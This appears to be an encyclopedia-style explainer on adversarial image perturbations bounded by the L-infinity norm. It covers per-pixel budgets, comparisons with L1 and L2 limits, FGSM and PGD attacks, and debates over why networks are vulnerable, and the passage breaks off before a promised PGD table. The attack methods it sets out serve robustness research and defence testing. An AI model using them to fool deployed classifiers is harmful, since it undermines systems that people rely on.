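# Adversarial image perturbations bounded by the L-infinity norm

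## Adversarial images and the limit on each pixel

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, mislabels it, although a person would still label it as before. The alteration can be very small, and researchers most often limit it by capping the change to each colour value separately. No value may change by more than a fixed amount, but all of them may change by that much at once. The largest change to any value is called the L-infinity norm, or maximum norm, of the alteration. Attackers search within the cap for changes that cause errors, and defenders train and test their models against the changes it allows.

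### Images, classifiers and gradients

A digital colour image is an array of numbers, with three for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Ordinary image files store each number as an integer from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255, so that every value lies between 0 and 1 and adjacent levels differ by 1/255, or about 0.004. Research on adversarial images often uses three datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, so each image has 784 values. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and each image has 3,072 values. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and a network that takes them at 224 by 224 pixels receives 150,528 values per image.

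A classifier is a function from such an array to a list of scores, one per class. In a neural network, the last step, called the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the answer. The loss is a number that measures how wrong that answer is. The commonly used cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the picture shows a cat and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.36. At a probability of 0.1, it would be 2.30. Training lowers the average loss by adjusting the network's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. An algorithm called back-propagation computes how fast the loss would change with each parameter, which shows which way to adjust them. The list of these rates is a gradient.

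As MIT's *Lecture 11* sets out, an attacker holds the parameters fixed and searches for a change to the input that makes the loss as large as possible. Back-propagation again supplies a gradient, this time with one entry for each colour value. The sign of each entry shows whether making that value brighter or darker raises the loss, and its size shows how quickly. If every entry for a CIFAR-10 picture had a size of 0.02, moving one colour value by 8 levels would add only about 0.0006 to the loss. Moving all 3,072 values by 8 levels, each in the direction that raises the loss, would add about 1.9 if the rates held steady, enough to lower the probability of "cat" from 0.7 to 0.1.

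### Adversarial examples and threat models

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples broadly, as inputs that an adversary designs to cause a machine learning system to make a mistake. This definition is too loose for experiments, because an attacker without limits could paint a dog over a cat, and "dog" would then be the correct label. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) notes that the correct label of a picture depends on human perception, which is hard to model or test. Researchers therefore start from a picture whose label they know and allow only a limited distance from it. In the usual definition, given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), an adversarial example for an image x with true label y is a point x + δ that the classifier assigns to a class other than y, where the size of δ is at most ε.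 Here δ is the perturbation, the array of changes added to the image, and ε is the budget.

Defending against attackers is only one of several reasons to study such inputs. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but a deliberate search may find it. They also see a gap between people and machines, since networks that match or beat human accuracy on ordinary pictures can drop to the level of guessing on altered ones.

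The limit on δ is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) describe the usual options in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong answer chosen beforehand. A white-box attacker knows the details of any defence as well as the network's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute its gradient. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the network. Some black-box attackers train a substitute network and attack that, hoping the same images will also fool the target. Others send the target a limited number of queries and use the probabilities it returns, or only the predicted class.

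Defences normally have to be tested against a white-box attacker, who knows how they work. Carlini and colleagues borrow this requirement from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the mechanism and keep only a replaceable key secret. They also require attacks to stay within the threat model stated for the defence. If a defence is claimed to resist perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1.5, an adversarial example outside that limit may show something about the system's practical value, but it does not refute the claim.

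### Four ways to measure a change

The size of a perturbation can be expressed as a single number in more than one way. For example, a perturbation of four colour values might raise the first by 3 levels, lower the second by 4, leave the third unchanged and raise the fourth by 12. This perturbation is written δ = (3, −4, 0, 12).

| Norm | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
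| L0 | Number of values changed | 3, −4 and 12 are not zero | 3 |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 3 + 4 + 0 + 12 | 19 levels |
| L2 | Euclidean length | √(9 + 16 + 0 + 144) = √169 | 13 levels |
| L-infinity | Largest absolute change | max(3, 4, 0, 12) | 12 levels |

On the scale from 0 to 1, the last three results become 19/255, 13/255 and 12/255, while the count stays at 3. The L0 "norm" is not strictly a norm, since doubling every change leaves it the same, but the name is still commonly used.

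The fourth measure, L-infinity, takes its name from a general formula. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives this formula, which raises each absolute change to the power p, adds up the results, and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the sum, and with p = 2 it is the Euclidean length. As p grows, the result depends more and more on the largest change. For the four values above, the formula gives 12.2 at p = 3 and 12.00002 at p = 10, and in the limit of infinite p it gives 12, the largest change.

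### The rule and the customary budgets

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) states the formal conditions that most work in the field shares. Under L-infinity they come to two:

- ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that every entry of δ lies between −ε and ε;
- x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d, which means that each of the d colour values of the altered image still lies between 0 and 1.

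The first condition limits the attacker, and the second ensures that the result is still an image. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also distinguishes between staying undetected and keeping pixel values valid. With a budget of 8 levels, a colour value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. A value of 250 may end anywhere from 242 to 255, because 255 is the maximum. The four-value perturbation in the table exceeds this budget only because of the 12, so reducing that entry to 8 would bring it within the limit.

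People often describe the L-infinity bound as a limit "per pixel", as Carlini and colleagues do when they write that the adversary cannot modify any individual pixel by more than ε. The phrase is exact for grey MNIST digits but loose for colour images, where the limit applies to the red, green and blue values separately. Under a budget of 8 levels, a pixel with values (120, 64, 200) may become (128, 56, 208), with red and blue raised by the full 8 levels and green lowered by 8. L0 changes can be counted by pixel instead of by channel, and Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once if any of its three channels has changed.

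Away from the ends of the scale, a budget of 8 levels leaves 17 possible settings for each colour value, so an image with 3,072 colour values has 17 to the power 3,072 possible versions, a number with about 3,780 digits. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly whichever version the attacker picks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing it exactly is in general intractable. In practice, testers run attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might have caused more errors.

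The size of the budget is a convention that differs from one collection of images to the next.

| Images | Customary budget | In levels | Share of the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5 | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8 | 3.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 4 | 1.6% |
| ImageNet, in many attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect | 16/255 | 16 | 6.3% |

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures come from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, sets the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Among the defences that Dong and colleagues collected, however, three for ImageNet were designed for 16/255, and one for CIFAR-10 with a mathematical guarantee was designed for only 2/255. A robustness score therefore means little without its budget. The notation also varies. The CIFAR-10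 budget is written as 8, 8/255 or, rounded, 0.031, and *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) reports results from one leaderboard at 8/255 and from another at 0.031.

The MNIST limit of 0.3 is much larger than the others because nearly all the pixels in MNIST images are either ink or blank paper. An attacker can raise blank paper from 0 to 0.3 and fade full ink from 1 to 0.7, and the stroke still stands out. The limit can't go much higher, though. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier could then recover the label.

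### How the norm became a standard test

By 2004, spammers were evading simple filters by adding innocent words to their messages. In December 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported that a hardly perceptible perturbation could make a deep network misclassify an image, and that the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on different data. The paper measured perturbations by Euclidean length. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the maximum norm with its fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. An ε of 0.25 on MNIST gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%, and an ε of about one level was enough to change a large network's answer on an ImageNet photograph. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues studied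 attack and defence mainly under the L-infinity limit and invited others to break their MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. The leaderboards that followed gave researchers the same models to attack under the same perturbation limits. In 2020, RobustBench began running one fixed set of attacks, AutoAttack, on every model it ranks, and its first paper drew on more than 120 such evaluations.

### What the norm stands in for

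Researchers use the L-infinity norm, which measures the largest change to any pixel value, as a substitute for one of two judgements about how people see an image. For Dong and colleagues, adversarial examples are usually supposed to be indistinguishable from the originals to the human eye, which is why the attacker may make only small changes. Croce and colleagues set a weaker requirement, with leaderboard budgets meant to be small enough that the true label stays the same. A photograph of a cat covered in visible coloured grain meets only the weaker requirement, because people can still recognise the cat but can also see that the image has been altered.

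MNIST at a limit of 0.3 seems to be one such case. In *Breaking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) showed a handwritten 1 after attacks of increasing strength and judged the noise at 0.3 to be visually obvious. They also produced adversarial digits in which the largest pixel change averaged 0.8, far above the limit, and found that these looked much cleaner than digits in which every pixel could change by up to 0.8. The two researchers judged a few sample images themselves, without a panel of viewers, and used only black-and-white digits, so their findings don't establish what people see in a colour photograph at a limit of 4 or 8 levels.

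The researchers who made the norm popular acknowledged that it is an incomplete measure of visual similarity. Mądry and colleagues chose it as a natural notion of closeness and called for more comprehensive ones. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric perfectly measures human perceptual similarity, and declined to say which is best. In 2026, Zhao still described the norm as a threat model, not a complete theory of what looks alike. Its advantage is precision, since anyone can check whether an image lies within the limit. Carlini and colleagues call norm bounds in general a highly limited picture of real threats, but give another reason to use them. A model that fails under such a narrow rule will almost certainly fail in practice, where attackers have more freedom.

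## How a limit on each pixel differs from a limit on total change

An L-infinity limit applies to each colour value separately, so a large change to one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change. An L1 or L2 limit applies to their combined change, so the more one value changes, the less the others can. This difference is small for an image with two or three values but very large for one with thousands.

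### A box, a ball and a cross-polytope

If an image had only two colour values, each perturbation could be plotted as a point, with the change to the first value on the horizontal axis and the change to the second on the vertical axis. A limit of 8 levels would confine these points to a square running from −8 to 8 in both directions under L-infinity, a circle of radius 8 under L2, and a diamond with its tips on the axes, 8 levels from the centre, under L1. With three values the shapes become a cube, a sphere and an octahedron, and with d values a hypercube, a ball and a cross-polytope. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the L-infinity region as a hypercube whose sides are twice as long as the limit.

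The points of the L-infinity box farthest from its centre are its corners, where every value has changed by the full limit. For a CIFAR-10 image, the box has 2 to the power 3,072 corners, a number with 925 digits. The farthest points of the L1 cross-polytope are its tips, where one value accounts for all the allowed change, and there are only 6,144 of them. All points on the surface of the L2 ball are equally far from its centre.

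Attacks push perturbations toward these extremes. If the loss rose at a steady rate with each colour value, the perturbation that raised it most would be at a corner of the box or a tip of the cross-polytope. In the ball, it would change each value in proportion to that value's rate. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) describes the same pattern in the steps of common attacks. An L-infinity attack uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, an L2 attack uses the gradient scaled to a fixed length, and an L1 attack uses only the gradient's largest entries.

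### How the norms bound one another

The square of the L2 norm is the sum of d squared changes. That sum includes the square of the largest change, so it is at least that big. None of the d terms is bigger than that square, so the sum is at most d times as big. Taking square roots gives:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

The left side is an equality when only one value changes, and the right side when all of them change by the same amount. The same reasoning without the squares gives the bounds for L1:

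‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ d · ‖δ‖∞

For L1 and L2, squaring the sum of the absolute changes gives all the squared changes plus some products that cannot be negative, so the L1 norm is at least as large as the L2 norm. In the other direction, the average of a set of squares is never less than the square of the average, so ‖δ‖₂²/d is at least (‖δ‖₁/d)². Rearranging this gives the upper bound:

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖₂

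The earlier example (3, −4, 0, 12) has an L-infinity norm of 12 levels, an L2 norm of 13 and an L1 norm of 19. The L-infinity norm limits the L2 norm to at most 24 and the L1 norm to at most 48. The L2 norm gives a tighter upper bound of 26 on the L1 norm.

Dividing the L2 norm by √d gives the root-mean-square change, a kind of average change per value. By the first pair of inequalities, this average can be no larger than the largest change. The gap between the two shows how unevenly a perturbation uses its per-pixel limit.

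### The numbers for CIFAR-10

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values, and √d is about 55.4. If every value changes by 8/255, the L2 norm of the change is 55.4 × 8/255, or about 1.74, and the L1 norm is 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96.4. The usual limits for those two norms are far lower. Croce and Hein give 0.5 as the usual choice for L2 and 12 for L1, though some studies use 4 for L1.

| Budget | Farthest one value can move alone | Farthest all values can move together | How many values can move 8 levels |
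|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 8 levels | 8 levels | 3,072 |
| L2, 0.5 | 127 levels | 2.3 levels | 254 |
| L1, 12 | 255 levels | 1.0 level | 382 |
| L1, 4 | 255 levels | 0.33 of a level | 127 |

An L1 budget of 4 would let four values change from 0 to 255 or from 255 to 0. Spread evenly over the whole image, it would change each value by a third of a level, which an ordinary image file cannot store. The same budget could instead change 1,020 values by one level each.

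Neither the 8/255 box nor the L2 ball of radius 0.5 contains the other. If every value changes by 8 levels, the perturbation is inside the box, but its L2 norm is more than three times the L2 budget. If only one value changes, by 100 levels, the L2 norm is only 0.39, but the change is more than twelve times the per-pixel limit. The ball would need a radius of 1.74 to contain the whole box, and the box would have to allow changes of 127.5 levels per value to contain the whole ball. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*, Croce and Hein (2019) give the general condition for L2 and L-infinity: neither region contains the other when the L2 budget is more than ε and less than √d times ε, where ε is the per-pixel limit. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that range is 0.03 to 1.74. For L1, the range is 0.03 to 96.4, and a budget of 12 is well inside it.

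The two researchers also worked out the smallest L2 norm of a perturbation that breaks both an L-infinity and an L1 limit. With limits of 8/255 and 12, the smallest such perturbation changes one value by just over 8 levels and spreads the rest of the L1 allowance evenly over the other 3,071 values, at about one level each, which gives an L2 norm of about 0.22. If nothing more is known about a model that withstands every perturbation within either limit, it is guaranteed to be safe only up to that L2 norm, which is less than half the usual L2 budget. For a linear classifier, their formula gives about 0.61, because the boundary between classes is flat, and a flat boundary that misses both the box and the cross-polytope must also miss the space between them.

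### Where attacks land in these shapes

Comparisons between norms depend on the sizes of the regions being compared. An early comparison by Goodfellow on handwritten digits favoured L-infinity, because an L2 ball of radius 3.96 contained both a natural 3 and a natural 7, while the L-infinity region kept the classes separate. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) objected that this L-infinity region made up only a tiny part of the L2 ball's volume, and that this share shrinks exponentially as the number of values grows. It proposed comparing regions of equal volume, though it said L-infinity was probably still the better choice in that case.

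Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020) showed in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* that an L-infinity box and an L2 ball of equal volume overlap very little when d, the number of colour values, is large. Suppose each colour value changes by a random amount between −ε and ε. The average squared change is ε²/3, so the L2 norm is very close to ε√(d/3). For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, that is 1.00, but the ball with the same volume as the box has a radius of only 0.84. Almost every random point in the box therefore lies outside the ball. By the formula in their proof, the overlap for CIFAR-10 is less than one part in a trillion. The paper's table gives a far smaller figure, 10 to the power −578, which does not follow from that formula.

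But attackers don't choose points at random, so the volumes alone can't show where adversarial examples lie. Araujo and colleagues also measured real attacks on CIFAR-10, using projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps and pulls the result back inside the budget. On an undefended network, attacks with an L-infinity budget of 0.031 had an average L2 norm of 1.40, about four-fifths of the maximum possible and almost three times the usual L2 budget. Attacks with an L2 budget of 0.83 had an average largest change of 0.075, or 19 levels. On a network trained to resist L-infinity attacks, the L2 attacks were more concentrated, with an average largest change of 0.2, or 51 levels.

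Croce and Hein ran a similar check in their 2019 paper, with budgets chosen so that no region contained another. On all four of their datasets, none of the perturbations from L1 attacks fell inside the L-infinity box, and none of those from L-infinity attacks met the L1 limit. Most of the cross-polytope's volume lay inside the box, but the L1 perturbations fell in the small part outside it. Of the perturbations from L2 attacks, 16% fell inside the box on CIFAR-10 and all of them did on MNIST, so a particular attack can stay in the part that two different regions share. The difference between regions still often matters for defences. In Croce and Hein's later paper, a network trained only on L-infinity attacks had a robust accuracy of 48.1% under an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 7.7% under an L1 budget of 12.

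An L-infinity budget doesn't limit how many values change, so an attack that alters one pixel can have the same norm as an attack that alters all of them. L1 and L2 budgets limit the total change but leave open how concentrated it is. Researchers have studied both properties by controlling them.

### Adding a cap to a total-change budget

Attacks with an L1 budget tend to make large changes to a few values. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether they need to. They kept the L1 budget B and added a cap c on each colour value, so that a perturbation had to meet three conditions at once:

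- ‖δ‖₁ ≤ B, the limit on the total;
- ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c, the limit on each value;
- x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d, the usual condition for a valid image.

A cap of 1 doesn't restrict the perturbation, because 1 is the full range of a pixel value. The experiments tested that cap and six tighter ones of 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 levels.

The attack applied the cap at every step. Whenever a step led outside the allowed region, the attack moved to the nearest point inside it. To find that point, the program shrinks every change by the same amount, stopping at zero, then reduces any change still above the cap to the cap. It adjusts the amount of shrinkage until the total fits the budget. Suppose an attack proposes changes of 60, 20, 10 and 5 levels, with a total budget of 40 and a cap of 16. Shrinking each change by 3.5 and then applying the cap gives 16, 16, 6.5 and 1.5, which add up to 40. Without the cap, the nearest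 point within the total budget is 40, 0, 0 and 0. Applying the cap to that result leaves 16, 0, 0 and 0, with 24 levels of the budget unused.

The main experiment tested three existing L1 attacks on six ordinarily trained networks, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet, for a total of 18 settings. The L1 budget was 4 for the small images and 20 for ImageNet. For each setting, the researchers looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success rate, measured on images the network had classified correctly before the attack. That cap was 32 levels or less in all 18 settings, with a median of 8. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success rate, while the largest change fell by a median of 80%.

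The perturbations also spread out. Shirian and colleagues measured this by dividing the square of the L1 norm by the square of the L2 norm. This ratio equals the number of changed values if all the changes are the same size, and it is lower if a few changes dominate. Its median nearly tripled. In one ImageNet setting, a cap of 4 levels lowered the success rate only from 89.0% to 85.0%. Using the whole L1 budget under that cap requires changing at least 1,275 colour values, still less than 1% of those in the image, whereas 20 could be enough without a cap.

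A capped attack's changes might have looked more even only because they added up to less. To check this, the researchers reran two of the attacks without a cap, giving each image the same L1 total that the capped attack had used on it. For one of them, the median largest change on CIFAR-10 was 78 levels without the cap and 16 with it. On ImageNet, it was 117 without the cap and 4 with it. The uncapped attack still succeeded on at least 97% of these images.

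Clipping a finished perturbation worked much less well than applying the cap during the attack. On 4,750 CIFAR-10 images with a cap of 16 levels, one attack succeeded on 92.2% of images when the cap applied throughout and on 46.7% when the researchers clipped the result afterwards. Another attack's success rate fell from 91.9% to 3.8%. Someone who tested only the clipped versions would have wrongly concluded that these attacks depend on large changes.

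The 97% figure compares each attack with its own uncapped run, which may not have been the strongest attack possible. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so a perfect search could never do better with a cap than without one. But on one ImageNet network, an attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap, 78.8% with a cap of 32 levels and 67.3% with a cap of 4. By the study's measure, the 4-level cap kept 106% of the uncapped success, but that was 85% of the best result in the series. For one of the three attacks, the capped and uncapped versions also used different methods to return to the allowed region, so the cap wasn't the only difference. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks that were given more computation still kept about 96% of their uncapped success. The choice of a 95% threshold matters more, since requiring 99% would raise the median cap from 8 levels to 32.

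Results were mixed on adversarially trained networks, which had learned from attacked images. The researchers tested four of these networks with two attacks each, and the median cap rose to 64 levels. For one attack on a network trained against L1 attacks, the cap could still be as low as 32 levels, but that attack succeeded on fewer than 9% of images even without a cap. On the two networks trained against L-infinity attacks, the same attack fell below the 95% mark under every cap tested. One would expect this, since networks trained to withstand small changes everywhere remain vulnerable mainly to large changes in a few values. But on one of those two networks, the other attack was as successful with a cap of only 4 levels as it was without a cap.

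L1 attacks on ordinary networks, then, mostly don't need to concentrate their changes. In 11 of the 18 settings, a cap of 8 levels or less on each pixel's change was enough. On the small images, such a perturbation also satisfies the usual L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10, and its L1 norm is at most one twenty-fourth of the largest that limit allows.

### Equal caps with different totals

Many comparisons of L-infinity attacks measure transfer, which is how well images built to fool one network also fool others. Researchers usually give every attack the same per-pixel limit and consider the comparison fair. In *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) found that attacks with the same limit can differ greatly in L2 size, and that perturbations with a larger L2 size tend to transfer better.

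With a limit of 16 levels on ImageNet, PGD typically produced a root-mean-square change of about 7 levels. The gradient is very large for a few colour values and small for most, and many values never get near the limit. Variants of PGD that carry momentum from one step to the next reached about 12 levels, and FGSM, which takes a single full-sized step, came close to the maximum of 16. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, these changes correspond to L2 norms of about 10.7, 18.3 and 24.3. FGSM's larger total change may explain why it had transferred better than PGD in earlier work.

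To test the link between L2 size and transfer, Chen and colleagues built adversarial images with seven attack methods on four networks and tried them on nine others, including three adversarially trained ones. They stopped every attack at the same loss on the network used to build the images. The methods that made larger L2 changes generally transferred better, with one slight exception in the ranking. They then added a term to the attack's objective that rewarded a larger L2 norm, and transfer improved in every case. Finally, they compared the methods at equal root-mean-square change, using 15 levels, and the differences in transfer almost disappeared.

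The second experiment is the most informative because it changed the L2 size while keeping the method, the per-pixel limit and the final loss fixed. The third is harder to interpret. The average change was 15 levels and the maximum was 16, so nearly every value must have changed by close to the limit, and the methods could differ in little except the directions of the changes. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both norms, since an attack can otherwise seem better designed when it has only made a larger and more visible change.

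*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of real computer vision settings, found that transfer was closely related to a perturbation's L2 norm and not to its L-infinity norm. Perturbations with a large L-infinity norm but a small L2 norm, such as those from Carlini and Wagner's attack, hardly transferred. Raising the L2 norm while keeping the L-infinity norm fixed could improve transfer.

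## How attacks work within the per-pixel limit

An attacker under a per-pixel limit must decide whether to raise or lower each colour value, and by how much. If the classifier only adds up weighted colour values, simple arithmetic gives the best choice. Attacks on neural networks apply the same arithmetic to the gradient. The gradient changes as the attack alters the image, so most of these attacks repeat the calculation many times.

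### The best perturbation for a linear score

A linear classifier multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the results. The total, written w·x, is its score. It might answer "cat" when the score is above some threshold and "truck" when it is below. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of each weight times the change to its colour value. No change can exceed ε in either direction, so a weight wᵢ can contribute at most ε|wᵢ|. It contributes exactly that much if the attacker raises the colour value by ε where the weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative. The perturbation that raises the score most is therefore:

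δ = ε · sign(w)

The score rises by ε times the L1 norm of the weights:

w·δ = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

To lower the score by the same amount, the attacker reverses every sign.

Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Moving one colour value by 8 levels changes the score by 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003. Moving all 3,072 values in the best directions changes it by about 0.96. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and a typical shift would be √3,072 × 0.0003, or about 0.017. The two perturbations are the same size under any Lp norm, but the first shifts the score about 55 times as far. A classifier can therefore be robust to random noise of 8 levels and still fail when an attacker chooses the signs.

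Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the largest possible shift grows in proportion to the number of colour values in an image, even though the limit on each value stays the same. With weights of the same size, an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values would allow a shift of about 47.

### The fast gradient sign method

The loss of a neural network is not a linear function of the image, but a linear function approximates it for small enough changes. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, then:

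loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ

The gradient g takes the place of the weights, and the best perturbation under this approximation is δ = ε · sign(g). FGSM uses this formula, which takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Because the formula uses only the sign of each gradient entry, a colour value that barely affects the loss changes by the full ε, as does one that affects it strongly.

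For logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation that the per-pixel limit allows. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate to 99%.

The best-known example in their 2014 paper is the ImageNet photograph of a panda, which a network mislabelled after a change of about one level. The paper gives this ε as 0.007 rather than 0.004 because the network, GoogLeNet, converts images to a different numerical scale. On MNIST, an ε of 0.25 allows changes of 64 levels. At that limit, a more complex network than the logistic regression model misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A network for CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 87.15% at an ε of 0.1, which does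 not correspond to 25.5 levels because the researchers had rescaled those images too. None of these networks had any defence.

### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, and that linear behaviour with many inputs is enough to produce adversarial examples. Researchers had first suspected extreme non-linearity. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Designers favour such components partly because nearly linear functions are easier to train.

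Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score w·x also grows with the number of pixels, so the attacker's shift need not grow relative to the score. They enlarged the handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, so having 51 times as many pixels did not help the attacker.

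However, an enlarged digit repeats the same strokes over more pixels, so the weights still line up with the image just as well. If the positive and negative terms in w·x mostly cancelled, the score would grow only with the square root of the number of pixels, and the attacker would gain from a larger image. The objection shows that the number of inputs is not enough by itself, but it doesn't rule out an effect in other cases.

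Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier that had no adversarial examples. Their images had random noise in the left half, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and give all the pixels on the right about the same weight. To reach the classifier's decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, and a person would also place that image between the two classes.

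Tanay and Griffin proposed a different cause. Natural images vary a lot in some directions of image space and hardly at all in others, and a boundary between classes can tilt along the directions with little variation. Suppose one class lies near the point (−1, 0) and the other near (1, 0), with almost no spread up or down. A vertical boundary through the middle is 1 unit from each class. If the boundary tilts until it is 5 degrees from horizontal, it still separates the classes perfectly but is only 0.09 units from each, so a small step up or down crosses it. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the tilt, because test images hardly vary in that direction either. Their mathematics covers linear classifiers, and they call their picture of the general case a severe oversimplification.

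Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) later tested the linear assumption directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network is linear in pieces, with a new piece beginning wherever a unit switches on or off, and they developed a way to find every piece that a straight line through image space crosses. The lines between images and their FGSM versions crossed many pieces, although on the strictest reading of the linear explanation both ends should lie on the same piece. For an ordinarily trained network, the median FGSM line crossed 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a line in a random direction, but for a quarter of the images the ratio was 0.99 or less.

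Sotoudeh and Thakur also checked whether neighbouring pieces have nearly the same slope, which would keep FGSM's approximation good. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line and found an average error of more than 250%. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in the image. This makes the resistant networks more linear, whereas one would expect them to be less linear if linearity were the weakness.

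Carlini and Wagner had earlier found that the target class's score changed mostly linearly along the line from the original image to the adversarial one, with a correlation above 0.9, for 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The two results seem to conflict but are compatible. A gradient has one entry for every colour value, and most of these can change a lot while the slope along one line stays fairly steady. A correlation above 0.9 also allows for a good deal of curvature, since y = x² between 0 and 1 has a correlation of 0.97 with a straight line.

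A newer explanation concerns the size of the regions that networks assign to each class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images to which a network gives, say, "cat" a probability above 0.9. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident enough, then estimated how many dimensions the samples filled. The participation ratio, which counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially, was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. A second estimate, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images.

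If a class region extends in nearly every direction, almost any image must lie close to it. In a simplified model, the three researchers calculated that each dimension missing from the region adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image. A region of 20 dimensions would be at a squared distance of about 500, nearly as far away as another random image, compared with about 50 for a region that filled all the dimensions.

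In a comparison of 18 networks with different levels of robust accuracy under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the more robust networks had class regions with fewer dimensions, and these regions were farther from random images. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250.

The sampling method links these two findings. Every sample starts as noise that varies in all 3,072 directions, and the search stops once the network is confident. If a tiny change is enough to make the network confident, the samples stay close to the original noise and so appear to fill nearly every dimension. The high dimension may therefore be partly another measure of how easy the network is to fool. The comparison also shows only a correlation, since nobody trained a network to have smaller class regions and then measured its robustness.

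The linear argument still explains how thousands of small changes can add up to a large one, and FGSM relies only on this effect. It doesn't explain why some networks are much more vulnerable than others, and Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a cause.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

If the loss were linear across the whole box, FGSM would reach the best corner in one step, and further steps would not improve the attack. In practice, attacks that take many small steps succeed more often, which Salvatore and colleagues count as evidence against the linear explanation. The standard attack of this kind is PGD, which usually starts at a random point within the limit. It then computes the gradient, moves each colour value by a small fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign for that value, brings the result back within the limit, and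 repeats.

The table shows three colour values over two steps, with a limit of 8 levels and a step size of 4. The random start and the signs are made up for the example. The third value begins at 252, close to the maximum of 255.

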